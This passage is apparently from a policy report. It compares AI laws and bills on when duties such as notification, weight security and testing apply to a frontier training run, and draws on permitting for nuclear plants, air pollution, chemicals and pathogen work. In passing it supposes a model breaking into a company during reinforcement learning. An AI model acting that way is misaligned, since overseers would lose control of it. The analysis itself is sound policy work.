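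Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's existing practice official. For example, OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners at the government's request, according to an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress. Axios reported on July 8, 2026, that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The review is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

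An approval rule gives the regulator much more power than a notice or a published report. It also avoids the forecasting problem, because the model exists by the time a company asks for approval, and anyone with access can test it. But in the example, approval protects the public only from day 240 onward, so it doesn't protect against the theft of a checkpoint on day 100 or a model breaking into a company during reinforcement learning. It could also lengthen the period before that protection starts, because the model stays on the developer's servers while it waits for approval, and staff may keep using it.

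A developer that expects to need approval has a reason to prepare early, because it would lose money if the regulator found its safeguards inadequate. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the regulator asks about the months before the application. The regulator could refuse models whose weights were poorly protected during training, so that a release rule would also indirectly regulate security, but the refusal would come after the weights had already been at risk.

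### Which duties come early

The table applies each law to the same run. "Established" means a developer that the law already covers because of an earlier model.

| Law | Status | What starts the duties | When they start in the example | Owed before anyone can test the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ operations, used or expected | Notice up to 46 days before training | Notice, and weight security if the Commission's reading is right |
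| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | Revoked; never final | More than 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned | Up to six months before training | Reports on plans and security |
| SB 53 and RAISE | In force; from January 2027 | Starting a run meant to pass 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue | Day 1, or already in force if established | Framework, including weight security |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill | Training above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and spending | Day 90 or day 148, or already in force if established | Framework and company registration |
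| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release of an advanced model | Before day 240 | Nothing under the approval rule |

The EU's law is the only one in force that requires notification when a particular training run is being planned. It may also require weight security earlier, if the Commission's position on research prevails.

California and New York require companies to secure model weights earlier, at a level each company chooses, but the state learns about the model later. The FRONTIER Act would do the same but set a federal minimum for security, at least in the July version, and would add some outside testing during development for the largest companies. The MONITOR Act moves testing earlier, but only to the days or weeks before release.

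No American law or bill in the table would now require developers to tell the government that a large run is about to start, although this is the least burdensome of the three duties and the one best suited to a compute trigger. The 2024 proposal shows that such a requirement could be short. Congress could add a question to the FRONTIER Act's registration form about any run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months, and require an update whenever the plan changed. A developer could answer it from its chip orders, without predicting what the model will be able to do.

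## Laws and proposals based on expected capability

Developers can work out training compute from their chip orders, but compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. A legislature can target the danger more directly by basing duties on what a developer expects its model to be able to do. Nobody can measure that ability before training, so the statute has to rely on somebody's judgement of it. It also needs to state how likely the ability must be before the duties apply, and lawmakers have mostly left this threshold vague.

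### California's safety determination

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, exempted developers from most duties if they could predict that a model would be safe. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analysed the March text, it also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to do about as well as those models on common benchmarks.

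An early version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility that the covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and account for abilities that outside experts could bring out by modifying the finished model. Most forecasts from proxy runs leave those abilities out.

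A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that couldn't make the determination could usually still train the model, but first had to secure it against unauthorised access, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer tested the model after training and could make the determination then. The March text barred training only if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

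The bill also excused reasonable mistakes made in good faith. A developer that had made the determination wrongly still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties.

Exempting models based on a forecast worked better for some dangers than for others. Suppose an exempt model gained a hazardous capability on day 60 of a 116-day training run. The developer could legally wait until day 146 to report the error, leaving the weights without the required protection for 86 days. Switching the model off would not recover a stolen copy, so a forecast was a poor basis for an exemption from weight security.

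The clause lasted only a few months. The April text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed "require" to "authorize", so developers no longer had to make a determination. It also renamed the result a "limited duty exemption". By June, a developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability to qualify for the exemption. A state Assembly committee then proposed abolishing the exemption.

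The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the main objection, from the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber argued that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model to find out whether it was safe, but could not train it until they had found out. The Chamber was wrong that they could not train it, because a developer without the exemption could train under safeguards. It had better grounds for doubting that anyone could give the assurance for a model that did not exist.

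The committee agreed that the timing was confusing. It also thought that a bill that treated every model above a compute threshold as inherently risky should not fully exempt some of them. The argument for the exemption was that it spared developers of harmless models the cost of precautions. The committee accepted that models of 10²⁶ operations might be "completely harmless", but preferred to let a new state agency adjust the threshold from 2027. Losing the exemption may not have mattered much to the largest companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, points out that many of them already did similar testing.

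People also disagreed about how sure a developer had to be. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the required level of confidence among the provisions opponents misrepresented. "Reasonable assurance" ordinarily means less than certainty, but the bill gave no figure, so a developer that saw a 3% chance of danger could not tell whether it met the standard.

Developers still had to make predictions after the exemption was removed. Under the committee's version, every covered developer had to adopt a protocol before training that gave reasonable assurance it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to name tests that would be enough to show this. However, a developer could no longer use its predictions to avoid the precautions. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the governor vetoed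 the bill on September 29, 2024, so no court had to decide what "reasonable assurance" meant.

### Permission to train

In April 2024, an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy published a model bill, a draft for legislators to adopt, that would have required some developers to obtain a permit before training. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a commentary on the text, the bill sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. The second tier was for systems with "a small chance of acquiring" a capability that could pose major security risks. This defined the tier by the probability of a future ability, but a system would initially fall into it by using at least 10²⁴ operations in its final training run.

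Developers in the second tier had to register a training plan, including the most compute they would use and the system's final scores on chosen benchmarks, which could only be forecasts before training. They then had to test the system every month and stop training if it reached 80% on any of certain benchmarks, because it would then belong in the next tier.

That tier would require separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment. Officials would score a training application partly on whether the developer had stated the model's maximum intended capabilities, explained why they were safe, and offered a theory predicting how they would develop. The developer would also need a plan for a model that departed from the prediction, which could include halting the run and telling the government. A proven ability to forecast capabilities would count in the developer's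 favour.

This gives developers a good reason to forecast accurately, since a poor record could lose them the next permit. It also favours established companies, because a new one has no record. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would forbid expression in advance. The commentary considers such critics too quick to call bills unconstitutional, but agrees with some of their concerns. The bill set no fixed pass mark, so a company could spend heavily on preparations without knowing what would get it a permit, and officials could favour companies they liked. Clearer rules would help with most of the list, but less with the prediction itself, because when a company applies, an official can check only the reasoning behind it.

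### Tier forecasts in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice make a less demanding forecast. They divide each major risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do. In their safety frameworks, they estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they should explain the assumptions behind it.

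Suppose a company estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and a 50% chance within two, and that tier requires a security upgrade that takes 18 months. If the company has not started the upgrade, the AI Office has good grounds to ask why. The AI Office could ask a more specific question if companies also had to state how long each tier's safeguards would take to build, because officials could then compare when a company expects to reach a tier with when its safeguards would be ready.

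Each company defines its own tiers, so one company's estimated date is weak evidence about another's, and a company can postpone its date by redefining the tier. The estimate also covers the company's models in general rather than a particular training run, so it is more useful for planning security work that takes a long time than for deciding whether one model needs protection.

### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

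A law can also limit how fast models improve. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal released as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, would give new powers to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

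Supporters call this kind of limit "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try it but objects that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. Such a limit needs an agreed measure of capability. A developer would also have to predict how much capability its next training run will add, or test often enough to stop before exceeding the limit.

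Limits on inputs are easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that companies use a smaller share of it to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. But a company with better methods can make more progress with the same compute, and a cap would give companies a strong incentive to label capabilities research as safety work.

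Anthropic has chosen a limit based on time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and the company's voluntary measures. Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and a proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If each model helped to build its successor, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year at most, and a 14-day wait up to 26. Developers can follow this rule without forecasting anything, but it doesn't limit how much each generation can improve.

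Hashim and colleagues see the 18-month delay before most measures take effect as the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, but such orders respond to dangers that officials have already noticed. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, growth limits could begin in December 2028. If the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 14 points a year, it would by then be 29 points higher than in November 2026. CAISI needs time to choose a measure and hire people who can apply it, but Congress could shorten the delay by requiring developers to file their expected growth immediately and making the limits binding later.

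### One forecast under four rules

The wording of a law matters most when a developer thinks its model will probably stay below a threshold but can't be sure. Suppose a developer's current model scores 40 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and the threshold is 60. The developer expects its next model, due in a year, to score 50, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 12 points. This gives a 90% interval from 30 to 70 and a 20% chance of crossing the threshold.

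A covered developer must notify the regulator, test checkpoints, and carry out a security upgrade that takes 18 months. Four ways of drafting the law lead to different results:

| Rule | What the developer must do | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply if it knows or should know the model will cross | Probably nothing | Writing "may cross" instead of "will cross" |
| Duties apply if the model should be more capable than one already tested | All three duties | The choice of tests and of the earlier model |
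| Duties apply if the upper end of its filed forecast reaches 60 | All three at the 95th percentile, none at the 75th | The percentile, and the width of the forecast |
| Capability may grow by at most 13 points a year | Keep the new model at or below 53 | The starting score and the measure of growth |

Courts have long experience with "knows or should know", which holds people to what a reasonable person in their position would have realised. Here the developer's own figures show that a crossing is unlikely, so it can fairly say that it didn't know the model would cross. Under "may cross", a 20% chance is surely enough, but perhaps 2% is too, in which case the rule would cover nearly every leading model. Stating a figure in the rule, such as a 10% chance, would remove this ambiguity. The developer would have failed the test in SB 1047's original wording, since nobody can reasonably exclude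 a 20% possibility.

A developer can exploit this standard by never making a forecast, so that no document shows it expected danger. "Should know" is meant to prevent this, but courts often judge what is reasonable partly by common practice, and if few companies forecast dangerous capabilities, not forecasting them will look normal. Most disputes would also reach a court only after a model had crossed the threshold, when the 20% chance would look like an obvious warning.

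The comparison rule requires an easier prediction, because the developer only has to accept that its new model will probably beat its last one. The developer is likely to be telling investors this already, and it forecasts the chance at about 80%. Forecasts from small runs are also better at ranking models than at predicting their exact scores. The drawback is that the rule covers almost every new frontier model, including the four in five that would stay below the threshold in this example.

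A legislature might therefore exempt small improvements, such as gains under 15 points. This developer would then avoid all three duties, and could avoid them again when it went from 50 to 60. The permitted gain would have to shrink as models approached the threshold. Developers could also argue for a comparison on tests where the new model does no better, so the law should name the tests and the earlier model. If weak elicitation made the earlier model look safer than it was, the comparison would contain the same error. A new company has no earlier model of its own and would have to use someone else's.

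A rule based on the upper end of a forecast lets the legislature choose how much risk to accept. If the law uses the 95th percentile, the duties apply when the forecast gives more than a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. If it uses the 75th, the chance must be above 25%. The percentile can differ between duties, following the break-even probabilities described earlier, so this rule can match duties to risk more closely than any of the others. If notification and testing are worthwhile at a 2% chance of crossing, and the security upgrade only at 30%, the law would use the 98th percentile for the first two and the 70th for the upgrade. This developer would have to notify the regulator and test, but not upgrade.

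This rule is also the easiest to manipulate. If the developer claimed a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 12, the 95th percentile would fall from 70 to just under 60 and every duty based on it would disappear, with the central forecast still at 50. To get the same result by changing only the central forecast, the developer would have to lower it to 40 and claim that a year's work would achieve nothing. Regulators would struggle to prove that a developer had understated its uncertainty on purpose, because honest forecasters also make their intervals too narrow. The rule also puts candid developers at a disadvantage unless overconfident ones are penalized later. A regulator could set a minimum interval width based on the errors in past forecasts, including those of other companies.

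The first three rules try to start the safeguards earlier. A cap on growth postpones the crossing instead. The developer is 20 points below the threshold and needs 18 months for the upgrade, so growth has to stay below

20 points / 1.5 years ≈ 13 points a year.

Even if the upgrade started today, it would finish six months after the model, so under the other rules it could be ready by the end of the run only if the developer also had to wait. Under the cap, the new model may score at most 53 when it is finished in a year. The developer forecasts a 40% chance that an unrestricted run would exceed this score, so it has to test checkpoints and be ready to stop. The cap must also come with a duty to carry out the upgrade, or the developer could use the extra time for something else.

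Disputes would mostly be about the measurements. If testing understates a model's ability by 10 points, a model that scores 53 is really at 63, which is past the threshold. A developer could also test its current model unusually thoroughly to get a high starting score, then put less effort into testing the next. A cap on a general index would be weaker still, because a model's skill in biology could jump while its average rose slowly.

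Who sets a growth limit matters as much as how it is measured. A developer that set its own limit at 30 points a year could comply and still cross the threshold in eight months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is designed so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". Applying that principle to growth limits would require CAISI to reject any limit that leaves too little time to build the safeguards.

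## Permits granted on predictions in other fields

A permit to train an AI model, like the one the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024, would be new for software, but governments have long had to decide whether to allow dangerous things before they exist. American officials do this for nuclear plants, factory rebuilds, new chemicals and pathogen experiments. In each field, someone predicts the danger, and the law specifies who checks the prediction and what happens if it is wrong.

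### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to build a nuclear plant can apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in two steps. To get a construction permit, it has to predict that a plant of its design can run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. Its engineers calculate how the reactor would behave in normal use and in accidents, and NRC staff check their work. The design can be unfinished, and some safety questions can remain open if the company has a research programme to answer them and the NRC is reasonably sure they will be answered before the plant is complete. Towards the end of construction, the company submits its final design and analysis and applies for an operating licence.

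In November 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a proposed Texas plant with four small gas-cooled reactors. The chemical company Dow has not yet decided whether to build it. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the NRC kept to its 18-month schedule, and the reactors need a separate operating licence before they can be fuelled. The permit relies partly on a prediction that the fuel's coating will hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. The emergency planning zone is therefore expected to be 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for conventional reactors. A prediction can thus justify reducing the precautions around a plant as well as building it, though this one rests on decades of fuel tests.

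The NRC (2026) described Long Mott as the third advanced reactor to get a construction permit that year. In March, TerraPower received one for a plant in Wyoming, and Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reported the start of construction in April. The NRC took 14 months to review the other plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee.

If the prediction is wrong, the NRC can demand changes or refuse the operating licence. The owner may lose a lot of money, but the plant has no fuel yet, so it has not exposed anyone to radiation. After serious construction problems, the owners of the nearly finished Zimmer plant in Ohio gave up on a nuclear licence in 1984 and converted the plant to burn coal.

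A company can instead apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, but it has to settle much more of the design in advance. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with criteria for passing, and the NRC must find that the plant meets all the criteria before the owner loads fuel. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, whose owners received a combined licence in 2012, had 398 items on its list. The NRC made its finding in August 2022. Most of the argument about safety takes place before construction, and the NRC later checks mainly whether the company built what it promised.

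### Air pollution and the DTE Energy case

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, relies more on the owner's own prediction. Under its New Source Review programme, the owner of a large plant needs a permit before making a change that would significantly increase emissions. The permit usually requires the best available pollution controls, which can be very expensive. To find out whether it needs one, the owner calculates

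projected increase = highest projected yearly emissions − emissions it may exclude − baseline emissions.

The baseline is the plant's average yearly emissions over 24 consecutive months before the change. The projection covers the five years after the work, or ten for some projects that add capacity. The owner may exclude emissions that the old plant could have produced and that are unrelated to the project, such as those from running more to meet growing demand. An increase of 40 tons a year or more in sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides requires a permit. The owner doesn't need approval for the calculation.

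In 2010, DTE Energy overhauled one unit of its coal plant at Monroe, the largest in Michigan, at a cost of $65 million. The day before work began, it sent the state a projection based on a computer model of the electricity market. The projection showed yearly emissions rising by 3,701 tons of sulphur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides, each about 100 times the threshold. According to the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), DTE then attributed the whole increase to growing demand and subtracted it, which left an increase of zero.

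The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued, but the trial court rejected the case as premature because emissions had not yet risen. The appeals court ruled in 2013 that the EPA could challenge a projection before the real emissions were known if the projection broke the rules for making one. However, owners could still start projects "without having EPA second-guess their projections", according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013). Schoonover (2015), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, objected that the ruling left the EPA only narrow procedural grounds for a challenge and undermined review before construction.

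The trial court took the ruling to allow only a surface check and dismissed the case again. In 2017, the appeals court reversed it a second time, but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Judge Daughtrey found that DTE had given no facts to support its subtraction. Outages had kept the unit idle almost 20% of the time, and the overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year, so the project itself would cause some of the increase. DTE's model predicted a fall in demand when the EPA reran it. Judge Batchelder voted with Daughtrey only because the 2013 ruling was binding. Judge Rogers dissented, arguing that DTE had followed the basic rules and that the EPA was in effect demanding prior approval.

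Emissions had not risen after the overhaul, but all three judges accepted that, under the 2013 ruling, this had no bearing on whether DTE had made its projection properly. It was also a poor test of the projection, because demand had fallen and, soon after the EPA sued, the trial court had ordered DTE not to run the unit harder than before. The case settled in 2020, ten years after the overhaul. According to the EPA, DTE agreed to emission limits at Monroe, and to install pollution controls or switch to gas at four other plants.

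The EPA had won the right to challenge projections but soon decided to make little use of it. Pruitt (2017), then head of the EPA, told staff in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* not to question an owner's projection unless it contained a clear error, such as using the wrong threshold. The EPA would not normally begin enforcement until measurements showed that emissions had risen. Pruitt also let owners take account of their own plans to keep emissions down. Later heads of the agency reversed course twice, each time with only a memorandum. Regan (2022), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, withdrew the policy without giving reasons. Zeldin (2025), in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, restored it, partly because Regan had put nothing in its place.

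A case against another DTE company, EES Coke, illustrates the harm that can result from waiting for real emissions. In 2014, the company asked Michigan to remove a limit on burning gas from its coke ovens. The company concluded from its own analysis that the change was not a major modification, and the state approved it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *United States of America v. EES Coke Battery, LLC* (2026). By 2018, yearly sulphur dioxide emissions had passed 3,200 tons, up from a baseline of less than 2,100. The EPA issued a violation notice in 2020 and sued in 2022. In February 2026, the court ordered the company to apply for the permits it should have had and imposed a $100 million penalty. The court found that the pollution had caused asthma attacks, heart attacks and early deaths, according to the Justice Department's *Court Orders EES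 Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*.

Owners can also rely on emissions reductions that have not happened yet. In July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a rule that lets them count a project's decreases as well as its increases when deciding whether they need a permit. FindLaw's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* describes a power company that has been building two gas turbines at a coal plant without a New Source Review permit because it expects to retire coal units there. Until it retires them, the coal units and turbines can run together and emissions can rise.

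### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make a new chemical generally has to notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. It must hand over the safety data it has, but it usually doesn't have to run new tests first. EPA scientists therefore make many of the predictions themselves. They compare the chemical with similar ones that somebody has tested, or use a formula based on its structure. One common type of formula, for fish, is

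log LC50 = a − b × log K

LC50 is the concentration of a chemical that kills half the fish in a test. K measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Scientists can estimate K from the chemical's structure. They find the constants a and b by fitting a line to test results for chemicals of the same class. If b is 0.9, a chemical with ten times the K kills half the fish at about an eighth of the concentration.

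Like a scaling law, such a formula extends a line through past cases, and it can fail for a similar reason. It works well for chemicals that do harm simply by building up in an animal's tissues, but it can badly underestimate the toxicity of a chemical that attacks a particular enzyme. In the early 1990s, the EPA and European officials compared the agency's predictions with laboratory results for 144 chemicals and found that accuracy varied considerably between properties.

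Before 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA took no action within the 90-day review period. Congress then required the agency to decide on every new chemical. If the EPA has too little information to judge the risk, it must issue an order that restricts the chemical, for example by limiting releases or requiring tests. These rules have made delays common. In 2023, Congress's audit office reported that the EPA had typically finished fewer than one review in ten within 90 days.

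The EPA can tighten its rules if a prediction proves too optimistic, and companies must report new evidence of substantial risk, but neither measure removes a long-lasting chemical from a river. In 2009, the EPA allowed DuPont to make GenX, a replacement for a toxic chemical used to produce non-stick coatings. The agency suspected that GenX would cause similar harm because the two chemicals had similar structures, so it ordered DuPont to capture 99% of what would otherwise escape. In 2017, people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. The EPA had been right to worry about toxicity, but its order did not cover the GenX that the plant had also been releasing as a by-product of another process.

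### Pathogen experiments

Pathogen research resembles AI training more closely than the other fields do, because the work itself can create the danger. A scientist might alter a flu virus to learn how it could adapt to humans, and a successful experiment leaves a more dangerous virus in the laboratory. The US government oversees this work mainly through conditions on research funding, so a laboratory with only private funding can fall outside the rules.

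A federal policy from May 2024 required special review of experiments "reasonably anticipated" to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. An outcome met that standard if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident it would happen, but possible outcomes that were highly unlikely did not count. The lead scientist made the first assessment, and an institutional committee checked it. For the most dangerous category, federal officials then weighed the risks and benefits before the laboratory received the money.

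These predictions rest on expert judgement, and experts can be badly surprised. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus while trying to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, until they had done so. The deadline passed in September without a new policy, so the suspension continued.

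To catch unexpected results, the 2024 policy required scientists to keep reassessing their work and report anything that brought it within the rules. Officials can also attach a more exact condition to a grant. In 2016, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group, support work on hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan, provided the experiments stopped if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Nobody had to predict whether this would happen, because the laboratory would be measuring growth anyway. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, while EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. A numerical limit can still fail if officials depend on the laboratory to report the result.

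### How AI training compares

| | Basis of the prediction | Past cases | Pace | Can the danger be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Well-tested physics | Hundreds of reactors | 14 to 18 months for recent permits | Yes, until fuel is loaded |
| Rebuilt factories | Good data on emissions, weaker forecasts of demand | Many projects at similar plants | No wait if the owner projects no significant increase | The plant can stop, but past pollution remains |
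| New chemicals | Good for some familiar types, poor for unusual ones | Tens of thousands | 90 days by law, often longer | Production can stop, but residues may last |
| Pathogen experiments | Expert judgement | Few close precedents | No single timetable | Not after an escape |
| AI training | Good for loss, poor for particular dangerous abilities | Few at the largest scale | Runs of weeks or months | Not after theft or publication of the weights |

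The scientific basis for an AI permit would be weaker than for a nuclear one. NRC staff can check a calculation of how hot a reactor would get because the physics doesn't change between designs. An AI developer's forecast rests on a fitted curve, and a new training method can change the curve. More past cases would help only if they resembled the next one. The EPA has reviewed tens of thousands of chemicals and can still misjudge one of an unfamiliar type. AI developers train only a few models a year at the largest scale, often with new methods.

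The length of the review is another obstacle. An 18-month review would take almost five times as long as the 116-day training run in the earlier example, so the plan would probably be obsolete before the agency approved it. Even a 90-day review, as for chemicals, would take more than three-quarters as long as the run. Plans for AI training are also less stable. A reactor's owner wants the design to stay fixed because the plant should run for decades, whereas an AI developer may change its data or training method partway through a run.

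The most important difference is when the danger begins. The NRC can permit construction based on an incomplete analysis because it checks again before the owner loads fuel. AI training has no equivalent of an unfuelled reactor, because somebody could steal a checkpoint before the full model is ready for inspection.

### What AI law could borrow

The data centre, however, exists before the model does, so an inspector can check whether its network is isolated and whether limits on outgoing data work without predicting what any model will be able to do. A permit for the site could list the tests in advance, as a combined nuclear licence does. For example, it might require that a team of hired attackers fail to get a dummy file the size of the model's weights out of the building within 30 days.

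The list could cover security and containment, but not the model's abilities. The NRC can specify what a finished plant must do because engineers know what makes a reactor safe. Nobody can write a similar list for a model's behaviour and be confident that a model that met every requirement would be harmless.

A site permit could cover many training runs. Under a comparable option in New Source Review, an owner accepts a ten-year cap on a whole plant's emissions and can then make changes below the cap without a full review each time. A permit could likewise allow an AI site to hold models up to the capability level its security was built for, and the developer would need a new permit only to exceed that level. The developer would notify the regulator of each run and test checkpoints during training, with a safety buffer, so measurement would replace most of the forecasting.

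DTE's arithmetic shows why adjustments to a forecast need scrutiny. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will score 70 on a test of weapons knowledge, where the threshold is 60, then subtracts 15 because it will train the model to refuse such questions. The resulting 55 might be a fair estimate of what ordinary users could get from the model, but someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. The law should specify which subtractions a developer may make for each duty, and require evidence for each subtraction before training starts.

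The chemical rule on missing information puts protection by default into law. A similar AI rule would require a developer whose proxy runs all scored zero to train under restrictions until it had better evidence.

The definition in the pathogen policy is less useful on its own. "Non-trivial likelihood" is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but like "reasonable assurance" in SB 1047, it doesn't specify a probability. Virologists share some experience of similar experiments, but AI forecasters have disagreed too much for expert opinion to settle many cases.

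### The case for and against training permits

Supporters of training permits can argue that only a decision made in advance can keep a dangerous checkpoint from existing. The EES Coke case supports them. The official system for correcting a wrong projection worked, but the final judgment came more than eleven years after the state's approval, and people breathed the pollution in the meantime. A stolen model could do damage much faster. An agency can also insist on better security more easily when the developer applies, before it has spent money on the run and has a large investment to defend.

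Opponents can reply that a permit adds little if the official cannot check the prediction behind it. Coal plants are well understood, yet after more than six years in court, the judges in the DTE case could not agree how far the EPA could question a projection. An official reviewing an AI forecast would have less evidence to work with, and would often have to either accept the developer's figures or replace them with another guess.

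Permit delays would also mostly affect harmless models. If one run in ten is dangerous and each waits 90 days for approval, harmless models account for 810 of every 900 days of delay. Leaving 50,000 chips idle for one such wait would cost $216 million at the price assumed earlier. Developers could avoid much of this cost by applying early or using the chips for other work, but small companies would find that harder. Some developers might move their training to a country that doesn't require permits. A new administration could also quickly change how strictly officials apply the rules, or freeze a whole field while it rewrites them, as the shifting policies on air pollution and pathogens suggest.

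These objections are strong against a permit based on predicted capability, but much weaker against one based on the site's security. Inspectors can verify security without repeating the work for each model, and developers have to put it in place before training anyway. A forecast could still help officials decide how closely to watch a run. The law would have more reason to require approval of an individual run if it were far larger than any before it, because past results would then be the least reliable guide. For the same reason, the official should mainly judge the precautions rather than the forecast.

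A permit law would have to define when training starts. The EPA faces a similar question about construction. In May 2026, it proposed letting builders of power plants, data centres and factories start work on parts that emit nothing, such as wiring and some concrete pads, before they have a major permit (EPA, 2026). An AI law could likewise let developers collect data and do small proxy runs without approval. It should require a permit before the first checkpoint worth stealing, and a developer shouldn't be able to avoid that requirement by calling the early part of a large run an experiment.

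The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. For a new site, the developer should have to wait, because poor security could lead to an irreversible theft. For another run at a site that already has a permit, the developer could be allowed to begin.

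## Holding developers to their forecasts

Officials have to take much of a developer's forecast on trust, whether the developer applies for a permit or only files a notice. If a low forecast brings lighter duties, the developer gains by forecasting low. The developer described earlier, for example, expects its next model to score 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The threshold is 60, and the developer's honest 95% upper bound is about 70. If it files a bound of 59 instead, it might avoid a $100 million security upgrade, and it loses nothing unless someone later compares the forecast with the finished model.

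### Four grounds for liability

The simplest law would make a developer liable for any score above its filed bound, so the regulator would only have to compare two numbers. But a 95% bound should be exceeded about one time in twenty, so honest developers would sometimes be liable by chance. To protect themselves, they would file bounds of 85 or 90 whatever score they expected, and the regulator could no longer tell which training runs deserved attention. They would also have a reason to test the finished model badly, since a low score would keep them within the bound.

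Liability for careless forecasting methods encourages developers to repeat their proxy runs, tune them properly and keep good notes. A lucky result would not excuse a bad method, just as DTE Energy's later emissions did not settle whether its projection had been proper. But nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a careful capability forecast. A regulator could publish minimum requirements, such as the number of repeats and an allowance for post-training, though some companies would then do no more than the minimum.

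A ban on knowingly false statements does not punish honest mistakes, but it requires the regulator to prove what somebody believed. It encourages developers to be truthful about what they know, but also to avoid learning more. A company could keep its researchers' doubts from the executive who signs the filing, or make sure those doubts are never written down.

The remaining option is to punish a developer that fails to report promptly when new evidence shows its forecast was too low. This is the most useful of the four for protecting a model, because the report can arrive during training. It is also fairly easy to enforce, since a checkpoint's test score has a date. The deadline should be a few days after the test result, not 30 days after training as in SB 1047's early version. On its own, however, the rule favours a developer that never tests its checkpoints and therefore has nothing to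 correct, so the law would have to require the tests as well.

### California's ban on false statements

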